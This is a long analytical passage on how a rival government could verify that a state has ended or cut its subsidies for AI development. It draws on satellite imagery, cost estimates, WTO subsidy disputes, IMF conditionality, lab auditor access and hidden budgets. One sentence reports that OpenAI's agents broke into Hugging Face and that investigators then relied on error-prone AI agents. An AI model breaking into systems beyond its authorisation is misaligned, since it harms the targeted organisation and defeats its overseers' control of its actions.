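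Images can also show whether official statements about construction are true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed parts of the foundations still missing, and in August the steel appeared to be only nearing completion. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". The same method could be used to check a government's claim that it had cancelled a building. This would be cheap, because low-resolution images are free and sharper ones cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

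Confirming that a data centre has closed is harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than operation, since a finished site changes little from above. If the cooling fans are stopped in one image, the cause could be a cool day or a repair. A verifier would want several images from different seasons and, if possible, electricity records or a visit.

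After confirming that a state-owned data centre has closed, a verifier still needs to find out where its chips went, because selling them below market price is a form of state support. If the centre sold 10,000 chips to a private developer at $10,000 below market price each, the developer would receive support worth $100 million. A registry could identify the buyer, but the verifier would need the sale contract to check the price.

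Aerial photographs can also help to uncover favourable treatment. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, officials had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. The company started removing the extra ones after the public complained, and an image from October showed 12. Officials would have been favouring xAI if they had knowingly let it ignore its permit while enforcing other companies' permits. The photographs can't show what officials knew, but they gave residents specific evidence to raise with those officials. Dated images of land clearing could similarly show whether a developer started work before it had permission.

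### The gap between what was built and what private investors paid

AI trackers now supply some of the numbers a verifier needs to estimate the cost of data centres using the CIA's method and subtract known private finance. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The cost is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and other equipment. A verifier who multiplied the total power on a site's permit by the higher figure would overestimate the cost by about $8 billion per gigawatt.

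Suppose a new data centre has 1 gigawatt of IT power, known to within 15%, and the cost per gigawatt is known to within 20% (both margins are illustrative). If the two errors are independent, they combine to 25% (the square root of 0.15² + 0.20²), so the data centre cost $38 billion, give or take $9.5 billion.

| Private money known to have gone in | Apparent gap | Range after allowing for the error | What a verifier could conclude |
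|---|---|---|---|
| $36 billion | $2 billion | −$7.5 billion to $11.5 billion | Nothing |
| $33 billion | $5 billion | −$4.5 billion to $14.5 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $18 billion | $8.5 billion to $27.5 billion | At least $8.5 billion probably came from elsewhere |

The margin of error for the site's power is optimistic. If the power estimate could be off by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, the cost could be from $27 billion to $53 billion, even if the cost per gigawatt were exactly right.

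Most of the support that American states give would be too small to detect within this $9.5 billion margin of error. Virginia's data centres saved 5.9% on exempt purchases. At that rate, an exemption on $26 billion of servers and networking equipment would be worth about $1.5 billion, less than a sixth of the margin.

Adding more sites doesn't make the estimate much more accurate. For 16 similar data centres, independent errors in the power estimates would partly cancel out, and the 15% margin would shrink to about 4%. But if the assumed cost per gigawatt is 20% too high, it is too high for all 16, so the combined error would still be about 20%, or roughly $124 billion on a total of $608 billion.

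Comparing two years can be more informative if construction and the error in the cost estimate stay the same. Suppose the true cost is $38 billion each year, but the verifier estimates $45.6 billion. Private investors provide $36 billion in the first year and the full $38 billion in the second, so state finance falls from $2 billion to zero. The verifier sees the gap between estimated cost and private finance shrink from $9.6 billion to $7.6 billion. The $2 billion fall is correct, but it looks like a 21% cut when state finance has ended.

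A gap also measures the money that is unaccounted for, which isn't the same as the value of the subsidy. If a state bank lends $15 billion at two percentage points below the market rate, the gap is $15 billion, but the developer saves only $300 million a year. A government guarantee leaves no gap because private banks supply the money. Cheap electricity doesn't create a gap either, because the developer pays for power after the data centre has opened.

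The total for private finance may be wrong too. Large technology companies pay for many data centres out of their general income, so their accounts may not show what they spent on one site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A verifier who counted only that cash might mistake the shortfall for state support, although the companies could be covering it with savings, bonds or share sales. Epoch AI's figures cover the capital needed by the time a site opens, some of which the owner may borrow and repay years later.

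The estimate of $6.4 billion for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is uncertain by a factor of 1.4 either way, which gives a range of $4.6 billion to $9 billion. Even if Huawei published exactly what it had spent there, the verifier could easily miss a grant of $1 billion.

Documents that researchers find while looking for data centres can be better evidence of state support than the cost estimates. The legal documents that Epoch AI used for Goodnight, a site belonging to the developer Crusoe, included a tax abatement agreement. Such an agreement names the company and the public body giving up the tax, which satellite images cannot show. A verifier could use a tracker's list of sites to decide which local tax offices, permit databases and utilities to check first.

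## Auditing with access to records

The surest way to check State A's promise is to send someone who has the right to read the relevant contracts. A contract for cheap electricity, for example, shows the price, which satellite images don't show and the developer's published accounts rarely include. Trade officials have worked this way for decades, because a government has to estimate a subsidy before it can put a duty on subsidised imports.

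### How an anti-subsidy investigation works

Most investigations begin with a complaint from domestic producers, though officials can also open one themselves. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, officials must first offer to consult the exporting country's government. They then send questionnaires and allow at least 30 days for replies. That government must list its programmes, their legal basis and the companies that benefit. The companies must supply accounts, tax returns, loan agreements and details of what they paid for land and materials. If there are too many exporters to examine, officials study a few closely and apply an average to the others that cooperate.

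Next, officials visit the companies and the ministries to check the answers. If a company reported a grant of $30 million, they look for it in the ledger, the bank statement and the award letter. They also pick large receipts from the bank statements and ask what each one was for, which can uncover a grant the company left out. Officials need the company's consent for a visit abroad, and the foreign government can object to the visit. Before making a final decision, officials have to disclose the main facts so that the other side can dispute them. The process should take a year and may not take more than 18 months.

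A company could defeat such an inquiry by refusing to answer, so Article 12.7 lets officials rule on the "facts available" if someone refuses access or withholds necessary information. Officials can then use the original complaint, news reports or the terms of similar programmes.

The European Commission's investigation of Chinese electric cars shows how much this rule can matter. The investigation opened in October 2023 and examined three manufacturers closely. The final duties took effect a year later and roughly match the subsidy the Commission found as a share of the cars' import value. They were 17.0% for BYD, 18.8% for Geely and 35.3% for SAIC. The duty was 20.7% for other companies that cooperated and 35.3% for those that didn't. Tesla, which had asked for its own calculation, faced a duty of 7.8%.

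The Commission had used facts available for part of SAIC's rate because SAIC had not supplied all the information requested, including on related companies. SAIC objected that the Commission had asked for the chemical formulas of its batteries. China's commerce ministry accused the Commission of abusing the facts-available rule to exaggerate the subsidies, and China challenged the duties at the WTO. SAIC is state-owned and may really have received more than BYD, but an outsider can't tell how far the complaint is right because the published rate doesn't separate what officials measured from what they assumed.

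American rules go further and let the Commerce Department give an uncooperative company the highest rate it found for a similar programme in an earlier case, without estimating what its rate would have been if it had cooperated. In 2025 the department set subsidy rates of about 3,400% for some Cambodian makers of solar cells that had stopped cooperating. Those rates imply that Cambodia gave the companies 34 times the value of their sales, which is not credible. Hanwha Qcells, which cooperated in the Malaysian case, got 14.64%. WTO judges have held that facts available should be a reasonable substitute for the missing information and not a punishment. In a dispute over Canadian paper, they ruled in 2020 against the American practice of presuming that undeclared help discovered during a visit was a subsidy.

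### Airbus: 36 steps and two more rulings

The WTO dispute over Airbus is closer to what a verifier of State A would do than an anti-subsidy investigation is. Judges in that dispute had to decide whether governments had really withdrawn support, whereas officials in an anti-subsidy investigation measure support that exists.

After losing the original case, the EU told the WTO in December 2011 that it had taken 36 steps to comply. The United States replied that most of them consisted of doing nothing and letting time pass. In September 2016, a WTO panel found that the EU and four of its members had failed to comply on 34 of the 36 measures, according to National Law Review's *World Trade Organization says EU has failed to comply Airbus ruling*.

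The panel accepted that many of the older loans had ended before the deadline. But it concluded that without them Airbus would not have been selling the A320, A330 and A380, which were still taking orders away from Boeing. In the panel's view, the EU therefore still had to address the harm.

The EU appealed, arguing in a submission published by the WTO that a government has no duty to remove the effects of a subsidy it has already withdrawn. The WTO's Appellate Body largely agreed. Its report, *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2018), held that a government cannot be required to withdraw a subsidy that no longer exists. The panel's count of 34 failures therefore makes the EU's final position look worse than it was.

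The EU still lost, because loans for the A380 and the newer A350 were outstanding after the deadline. Airbus was paying below-market interest on the A350 loans. The Appellate Body found that without the remaining loans Airbus could not have launched the A350 when it did or continued to develop the A380, and that Boeing had lost sales as a result.

European governments then amended the loans. Airbus (2018) called the changes "minor adjustments" and said the terms now matched market conditions but would stay confidential. Outsiders could not check this, but a second panel could because it had access to the contracts. It compared the amended A380 loans with a market benchmark, as the contents of the WTO report show. The EU also argued that Britain had repaid its outstanding A350 loan in 2018, that the benefit of the older loans had worn off with time, and that Airbus had announced it would stop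 making the A380. Keaten's *WTO panel* reports that the panel ruled in December 2019 that the EU had still not complied. By then the United States had put tariffs on nearly $7.5 billion of European goods.

Repaying a loan returns the money, but Airbus also gained from having the money on easy terms when it was deciding whether to build an aircraft that it can sell for decades.

### Boeing: a repeal that nobody tested

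In June 2017 a WTO panel found that the United States had dealt with every programme at issue in the EU's case against American support for Boeing except one, a reduced rate of business tax that Washington State charged aircraft makers. *WTO upholds ruling against Boeing tax break* (Gates, 2017) reports that the reduced rate was worth about $800 million to Boeing between 2004 and 2016.

An appeal ruling in March 2019 left the tax rate in breach, and each side claimed to have won on the rest. USTR's *U.S. Notifies Full Compliance in WTO Aircraft Dispute* (2020) states that the EU challenged 29 programmes and failed on all but the tax rate. Airbus (2019) announced that the judges had classed several more American programmes as illegal subsidies. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because judges can find that a programme is a subsidy without finding that it harmed a competitor.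 A verifier who read only one of the press releases would be misled about the ruling.

Washington State repealed the reduced rate in a law of 25 March 2020, which took effect a week later. On 6 May the US government notified the WTO that it had fully complied. An arbitrator was already working out how much the EU could retaliate, and the United States told him about the repeal on 13 May, according to Third World Network (2020).

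The EU didn't accept that the repeal had ended its right to retaliate, and the arbitrator left the question open. His decision, WTO (2020), refers to the "purported elimination" of the tax rate. He considered only the harm done in 2012–15, which he valued at about $4 billion a year, as USTR explained. That was nearly ten times what the United States had proposed and less than half what the EU wanted, according to Associated Press' *Rule EU can impose 4 billion in tariffs over Boeing support*. The US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, said the award authorised nothing because the tax break was gone. The EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said it allowed the EU to impose tariffs, and the EU did so the next month.

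Nobody with authority ever ruled on whether the repeal worked. An auditor could have found out quickly from Boeing's next tax return. The repeal raised the tax rate for aircraft makers from 0.2904% to 0.484%, so Boeing's tax should have increased by about $19 million for each $10 billion of sales. The auditor would also have needed to read the rest of the law, which allowed part of the discount to return if the United States and the EU settled their dispute.

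An auditor should record both when a support measure ended and when its benefit will end. Suppose State A gives a developer $500 million for servers at the start of 2026 and closes the programme a year later. If the servers last five years, the developer will be training models on them until the end of 2030. WTO judges look at how long a subsidy was expected to last when the government granted it, and an auditor could take that figure from the award papers.

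The Appellate Body has a good case for its view that an expired subsidy is over, because otherwise no government that had ever helped an AI developer could show that it had stopped. But the subsidised servers would still be training models, so the auditor should report the programme as closed and list the surviving benefit beside it.

### Paying only after the check

WTO rulings on Airbus and Boeing came years after the governments claimed to have complied. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) checks promises much faster, because it lends in instalments and governments want the next one.

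A government that borrows from the IMF often promises to cut fuel or electricity subsidies. It signs a memorandum that defines each target, the data used to measure it and the date of the test. IMF staff visit, compare the results with the targets and report to the executive board, which decides whether to release more money. The board can require the government to raise prices before the board meets. It can also waive a missed target, and it can demand early repayment if it released money on the basis of false figures.

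Jordan kept its promise to cut fuel subsidies. It agreed a loan of about $2 billion with the IMF in August 2012 and ended subsidies on most fuels that November, despite violent protests. It then adjusted prices monthly in line with the world market, and was still doing so when the loan programme ended in 2015. The IMF could easily check this because pump prices are public. The sharp fall in oil prices from mid-2014 also made the promise easier to keep.

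Pakistan reversed its cuts within a month of passing an IMF review. The IMF released about $1 billion on 2 February 2022. On 28 February the prime minister, Imran Khan, lowered the price of petrol by 10 rupees a litre and of electricity by 5 rupees a unit, and promised to keep them down until June. The IMF withheld the next instalment. Khan lost office in April, his successor raised prices again, and the IMF paid about $1.1 billion at the end of August. The February review may have been accurate at the time, but the subsidies were temporary because Pakistan still had IMF money to receive.

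Neither the United States nor China borrows from the IMF, so an agreement on AI would need something other than loans to withhold. State A's rival could make each of its own cuts only after an auditor had confirmed State A's previous one, or it could tie export licences for chips to the audit's result. IMF staff rely heavily on figures from the finance ministry and the central bank, and they have no general right to inspect companies' books. This weakness would matter more for AI than for petrol, because they could easily miss a cheap loan from a provincial bank to a developer.

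### Whether the new AI auditors could see funding records

Outside reviewers gained unusual access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed that an independent auditor or evaluator would assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method. The controls concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so an auditor working under the accord would have no reason to ask about a state loan.

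Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further earlier that month by promising to admit "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is the most generous so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

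METR probably can't see funding records, even though they are not on that list of exclusions, because assessing a model's risks doesn't normally require the company's tax returns or loan agreements. Two of the exclusions would also limit an audit of state support, since records of a government's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could count as customer data, and a lawyer's advice on the terms of a state investment is privileged.

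OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see material such as source code, training data and technical documents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI decides which staff Apollo may interview. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking a government's commitment on subsidies would be even further outside their remit.

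*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest proposal to a funding audit. It recommends that auditors see how a company allocates its compute, read its governance records and interview its staff. Compute records would show how much of a data centre a frontier developer was using. State A's operators have to prove that share if they want some of their support left out of the total. Board papers might mention a state loan. But the proposed audits cover only safety and security, which do not include finding out who paid for the chips.

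Ordinary financial auditors are a better starting point because they already read loan agreements and tax returns. But they usually judge whether the accounts are fair overall, so they may ignore a discount that is small relative to the company's finances. State A would have to commission a separate report on state support, with a much lower threshold for what counts as significant.

### An audit designed for AI support

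State A shouldn't choose the auditor alone, because an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Its rival shouldn't choose alone either, because the rival might send spies. The WTO uses a workable compromise for its dispute panels. The two sides try to agree on the members, and if they can't within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to appoint them. Citizens of the disputing countries normally can't serve. For an AI audit, both governments could pay into a fund in advance so that neither could cut off the money after an unwelcome finding.

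Auditors' commercial ties also need attention. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no evaluator should assess a laboratory with which it has other significant business. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. An auditor of state support should likewise have no large contracts with State A's ministries or state banks.

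The auditor would then need records from both sides of each transaction.

| Record | Who holds it | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Loan agreements, guarantees and side letters | Lender and developer | Interest rate, collateral, repayment dates, and differences between the two copies |
| Bank statements and ledgers | Developer | Money from public bodies that State A left off its list |
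| Tax returns and exemption certificates | Tax office | Tax saved compared with the normal rate |
| Electricity contracts and bills | Utility and data-centre operator | A price below the published tariff |
| Investment papers | State fund | The return it expected when it bought the shares |
| Compute logs and rental contracts | Data-centre operator | The share of the site that frontier developers used |
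| Application and approval dates | Permit office and grid company | Later applications that officials handled first |

Auditors need copies of records from both parties to a transaction because a company can forge its own. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian banks turned out not to exist. Its auditor had approved the accounts for years and relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. An auditor in State A should therefore get loan terms from the lender as well as the developer.

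The auditor could not check everything and would have to take a sample. Suppose State A lists 400 measures, and 20 of them account for 85% of the value. The auditor could check all 20 and a random 60 of the other 380. If State A had misreported 19 of the smaller measures, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it had misreported only one, the chance would be 16%. The sample would therefore probably catch careless reporting but miss a single deliberate lie about a smaller measure. It can't catch a measure that State A never listed, so the auditor would also need to start from the developers' bank statements and trace large receipts back to the list.

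Going through records takes time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated and got six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. An audit of several hundred subsidies would take months, and the agreement should state how many days the auditors get so that State A can't limit their time later.

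### Keeping contracts and model secrets confidential

An auditor of state support can do most of the job without learning how any model works. The price of electricity is in the contract, and the auditor never needs the model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training. SAIC's complaint about its battery formulas illustrates the risk of asking for too much. Auditors who request technical secrets unrelated to the subsidy give companies a respectable reason to refuse everything else.

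Compute logs are the exception, because they could reveal the size and timing of a secret training run. An independent technician could read them on site and give the auditor only the percentage of the compute that frontier developers used.

The contracts are commercially sensitive, but there is plenty of experience in handling such documents. In the Airbus case, the WTO adopted special procedures for two classes of secrets, business confidential information and highly sensitive business information, and the published rulings have asterisks in place of the secret figures. METR sorts what it learns into six levels, from public to material that only a few of its staff may see (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

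State A's rival should receive the total for each kind of support, even if details of individual contracts are redacted. If only one developer has a state loan, the total would reveal the loan's amount, so the auditor could give a range instead. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has a good rule for disputes over redactions. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

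### What insiders may report

Officials and employees should be free to tell the auditor about an undisclosed measure, a side letter or an order to rename a grant. Military plans, customers' data and the workings of a model would stay protected. The auditor should choose whom to interview and meet each person alone.

Recent events at OpenAI show why the right needs to be in writing. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk. Such fear would limit what an auditor could learn from staff, whatever the reason for the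 dismissals.

The auditor also has to guard against insiders who are mistaken or have a grudge. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm. Independent evidence of state support will often exist, because the lender has records of a loan as well as the borrower. If an employee of the developer describes a secret discount, the auditor can ask the state bank for its copy of the agreement.

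### What should follow a refusal

If State A won't hand over a record, the auditor should report the refusal and value the missing measure using a rule the parties agreed on beforehand. Suppose State A refuses to disclose the interest rate on the $4 billion loan that saves a developer $100 million a year. The auditor could assume the loan is interest-free, which makes it worth $220 million a year at a market rate of 5.5%. State A could then take $120 million off its total by disclosing the rate.

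The rule works only if the assumption is at least as bad as the truth. If the bank does not expect to be repaid, the loan is a $4 billion gift, and State A would gladly stay silent and accept a figure of $220 million a year. The auditor should therefore be able to assume something worse, but only where there is evidence for it, such as repeated postponements of the repayment date. If auditors could choose any number, they would end up with figures like those for the Cambodian solar companies, and State A could dismiss the audit as a penalty.

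State A may also have honest reasons to refuse, particularly where the armed forces are involved. The auditor could propose that one cleared person read the contract in a secure room and report only its subsidy value. If State A refuses that too, the auditor should list the assumed amount separately from the amounts it checked, so the rival can see how much of the total depends on documents the auditor was not allowed to read.

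## Reaching a verdict, and what cannot be seen from outside

After reviewing the budgets, company accounts, satellite images and audit reports, a verifier has to say whether State A kept its promise. The evidence will rarely justify a plain yes or no, so the verifier needs four possible findings: confirmed, consistent with the claim, undetermined and contradicted.

"Consistent with the claim" means the checks found no hidden support and probably would have found any that existed. If the checks would probably have found nothing even if hidden support existed, the finding should be "undetermined". "Confirmed" also requires access to contracts, and "contradicted" requires evidence that leaves no reasonable way for the claim to be true.

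| Claim | Confirmed | Consistent | Undetermined | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Auditors traced the developers' large receipts and found no public money or cheap terms after the date | The laws are repealed and the published accounts show no support, but nobody has seen the contracts | Large developers publish no accounts, or state banks keep their loan terms secret | One loan or award still benefits a developer after the date |
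| Partial cut | Audited totals for both periods show a big enough fall at every plausible interest rate | Every channel that outsiders can measure fell by enough, and the others are probably small | The estimates allow both a kept and a broken promise | Even the lowest estimate is above the target |
| End to preference | Application records show that foreign firms got the same terms | The rules are now open to all, but few foreign firms have applied | Officials have discretion and publish nothing about rejected applicants | A rule shuts out foreign firms, or officials treated a similar foreign application worse |

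To verify a partial cut, the verifier has to know whether the errors in its estimates for the two years are related. Suppose support was worth between $3 billion and $4 billion in the baseline year and is worth between $2.2 billion and $2.8 billion now. If the errors are unrelated, the fall could be anywhere from 7% to 45%, and the verifier can't tell whether State A has made a promised 20% cut. But if all the uncertainty comes from one market interest rate that applies to both years, $3 billion pairs with $2.2 billion and $4 billion with $2.8 billion. The fall is then between 27% and 30%, so State A has kept its promise.

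The verifier should also give a finding for each channel, such as "confirmed" for grants and "undetermined" for loans from state banks. The overall finding can't be stronger than the finding for any channel where the state could hide a large amount of support.

When a finding is undetermined, Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious organisation more closely, and then demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a government can't commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

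### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a verifier runs five checks, each with a 30% chance of finding hidden support. If the checks are independent, there is a 17% chance that all five will miss it (0.7⁵) and an 83% chance that at least one will find it.

Checks that look separate often use the same information. If State A leaves a loan out of its budget, the loan may also be missing from its award database, its WTO notification and its report to the legislature. If four of the five checks rely on the same disclosures, the verifier has only two independent checks. If each has a 30% chance of catching hidden support, the chance that at least one catches it is only 51% (1 − 0.7²).

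Suppose 1,000 governments hide support, 1,000 don't, and the checks never raise a false alarm. All 1,000 honest governments pass. With five independent checks, 168 of the others pass too, so there is a 14% chance that a government that passes every check is hiding support (168 out of 1,168). With four checks that rely on the same disclosures, 490 of the others pass, and the chance is 33%.

A government that wants to hide support will also choose the route where the checks are weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that route. The next table adds a case in which State A uses a provincial fund that each check would catch only 5% of the time. The last column is for a verifier who starts out 80% sure that State A is cheating.

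| Checks | Chance that all miss | Chance of hidden support after a clean result, from even odds | The same, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent, 30% each | 17% | 14% | 40% |
| Five, but four rest on the same disclosures | 49% | 33% | 66% |
| Five independent, 5% each | 77% | 44% | 76% |

In the last row, a clean result tells the verifier almost nothing.

Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might consider sufficient. A verifier starting from even odds would need seven independent checks to find nothing, if each had a 30% chance of catching hidden support. Six would leave a 10.5% chance that hidden support existed. A single audit with a 90% chance of catching it would be enough, because a clean result would leave a 9% chance. Better access is therefore usually more useful than another weak check from outside.

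If each of the five independent checks has a 5% false alarm rate, 23% of honest governments will set off at least one alarm. If hidden support seemed as likely as not before the checks, at least one alarm raises its probability to 79%. That is enough to justify asking for documents, but not a finding of "contradicted".

All these detection rates are invented. A verifier could estimate real ones by applying the checks to subsidies that auditors or courts have already uncovered and counting how many the checks would have found.

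### Displacement

A government can mislead others by truthfully announcing the end of one kind of support while another kind grows. China's support for electric cars is a well-documented example. The central government reduced its rebate for buyers in 2022 and abolished it from 2023. *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that five kinds of support, including the rebate and an exemption from the 10% sales tax, totalled $45.8 billion in 2022 and $45.3 billion in 2023. The exemption grew by $9.3 billion, which almost offset the combined fall in the other four kinds.

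The Chinese tax authority's figures for the exemption are less than half of CSIS's estimates. If the authority is right, total support fell from $28.6 billion to $22.9 billion, or 20%. CSIS preferred its own estimates because the authority had published only two years of data and had not explained its assumptions. A verifier would have confirmed a claim that China had ended the national rebate and called a claim of a 20% cut undetermined. The evidence would have contradicted a claim that China had stopped supporting electric cars.

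This kind of displacement can happen without anyone planning it. The tax exemption already existed, and its cost rose with car sales. The warning sign was that it grew in the same year that another measure ended. Some support may also have moved to suppliers, since government subsidies to the battery maker CATL rose from $76.7 million in 2018 to $809.2 million in 2023. If subsidies for AI developers fall, a verifier should also check subsidies for chipmakers and data-centre builders.

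China's average support per car fell by about 65% between 2018 and 2023, but its yearly total rose because people bought many more cars. Defenders of China could cite the per-car figure, and a government could make a similar claim about AI by reporting its support per chip.

Displacement can take at least four routes.

| Route | The true statement | Sign that support has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Centre to regions | The national programme has closed | New local schemes or tax refunds where developers are building |
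| Grants to loans | Grants have ended | State banks lend more to the same companies, at lower rates than similar borrowers pay |
| Civilian to classified budgets | The civilian agency no longer pays | The same contractors and descriptions reappear under a new project name |
| Home to foreign subsidiaries | No company at home receives support | The accounts of the whole group still show support, or a subsidiary abroad is building more than the group has paid for |

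China's auditors have found many examples of unauthorised local support. Caixin's *Beijing Urges Better Control Over Local Government Debt* (2021) reports that 15 cities and provincial-level regions gave companies 23.9 billion yuan in tax rebates they had no authority to make. Shine's *Auditors uncover some questionable accounting* describes an earlier review, which found that local governments had returned 12.57 billion yuan of tax and land revenue to companies and labelled it "government grants" or "fiscal subsidies". The practice continues despite central rules. Caixin's *China Intensifies Crackdown on Illicit Local Tax Incentives* (2026) reports that in 2025 the national tax authority passed 389 leads to local tax bureaus and pressed for the repeal or revision of illegal tax agreements. Beijing could therefore sincerely promise to end support for AI while cities continued it.

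China supported Chinese-owned companies that made glass-fibre fabrics in Egypt, in an economic zone run jointly by the two countries, and exported them to the EU. The European Commission put anti-subsidy duties on the fabrics, and the companies objected. The EU's General Court ruled that a subsidy from China could be attributed to Egypt, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A subsidy granted by China can be attributed to Egypt* (2023). An AI developer could similarly train its models in a foreign data centre that its home government had financed. State A's commitment should therefore say that support for a developer's foreign subsidiaries counts.

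### How a cancelled American programme survived

Total Information Awareness, a US Defense Department project to search personal records for signs of terrorist plots, shows how work can move into a classified budget. In September 2003, after a public outcry, a committee from both houses of Congress voted to withdraw the project's funding. But IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported that the law let eight related programmes continue elsewhere in the same research agency and moved other research to an intelligence programme with a secret budget. David Sobel, a privacy lawyer, warned that closing the project's office would drive the government's data mining "underground".

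National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) found that two of the most important parts of TIA had moved to a research group at National Security Agency headquarters. They had new names, Basketball and Topsail, but the money often came through the same contracts. An employee of one contractor had reminded colleagues by email to describe the original programme as "terminated".

The wording of public documents helped reveal the connection. A Defense Department document described Basketball as a prototype "for early warning and decision-making", and the full description matched the wording of 2002 contract papers for part of the original programme. Someone verifying cuts in state support for AI could search new defence contracts for the descriptions, companies and managers of cancelled civilian projects.

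The discovery took more than two years and also depended on leaked emails and unnamed sources. By then the government was already cancelling Topsail. Even Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the effort to close the programme, had to ask intelligence chiefs at a hearing whether it was continuing elsewhere. Two said they didn't know, and a third would answer only in a closed session.

### Secret budgets and informal orders

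If a government changes the descriptions as well as the names, outsiders may find no trace of a move into a classified budget. They can estimate the size of secret spending, but their estimates may differ even on whether it is rising or falling. Beaver compares two sets of figures for Soviet military spending in the 1970s. SIPRI, which relied on official Soviet statistics, put it at about $63 billion a year in 1970–1973 and slightly less after that. The CIA's estimates for 1970–1973 were about twice as high and rose to around $156 billion by the end of the decade. SIPRI later raised its figures substantially.

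AI research may be even harder to detect than a weapons programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Unless State A lets a cleared auditor examine its classified spending, the verifier should list that spending as unexamined and should not confirm that state support has stopped completely.

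Informal orders are also hard to detect. A minister can call the head of a bank and suggest that a developer deserves a loan, and nobody has to write anything down. The bank may act without being asked, because its managers know what the government wants.

The verifier can sometimes count support without finding a government order for it. CSIS cites a World Bank finding that China's car industry as a whole borrowed at about 2% in 2022, half the average rate for commercial and industrial loans. If a state bank gave an AI developer a similar discount, the discount would count under State A's commitment whatever the bank's motive, because the bank is a public body. A private bank's discount counts only if the government was behind it. Several private banks might lower their rates in the same week because of an official's phone call or because the developer had just reported good results. Without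 a witness, the verifier could not tell which, and the finding would be undetermined.

### Old support and unequal visibility

State support can keep helping developers after it ends, so an auditor would list the subsidised servers alongside the closed programme. If State A had paid for $2 billion of servers every year, each lasting five years, ending the payments would reduce the subsidised servers in use by only a fifth in the first year. A training method that a developer discovered with public money has no fixed lifetime. CSIS makes a similar point about electric cars. It estimates that Chinese support was worth $230.9 billion over 15 years, and says this had changed the market for foreign competitors, whatever happened next.

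The same checks are more likely to catch hidden support in an open state than in a closed one. Journalists in Ohio could obtain the state's contracts with Amazon and Google, whereas Chinese companies have been publishing less about their grants. Suppose a rival starts with a 50% chance that a state is hiding support, and each of five independent checks would catch it 30% of the time in an open state and 10% in a closed one. If all five find nothing, the chance of hidden support is still 14% in the open state and 37% in the closed one. A rival that treated the two results as equal would reward secrecy. It should require the same confidence about both states, so the closed state would have to admit auditors to more of its records.

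The United States isn't more transparent than China in every respect, however. Some of the best evidence of hidden Chinese support comes from the Chinese government's own auditors. Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026) reports that they found 21 provinces and municipalities had inflated their revenue by a combined 60 billion yuan in the previous year. Many American states don't disclose what their data-centre tax breaks cost, and several leading American developers are private companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 1.12 million of the 4.5 million AI chips that researchers had not traced to a particular company were attributed to China.

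### Looking only for support that matters

One reply to these difficulties is that, under the arms control standard of effective verification, a verifier would only need to detect hidden support large enough to affect frontier training, and to detect it in time to respond.

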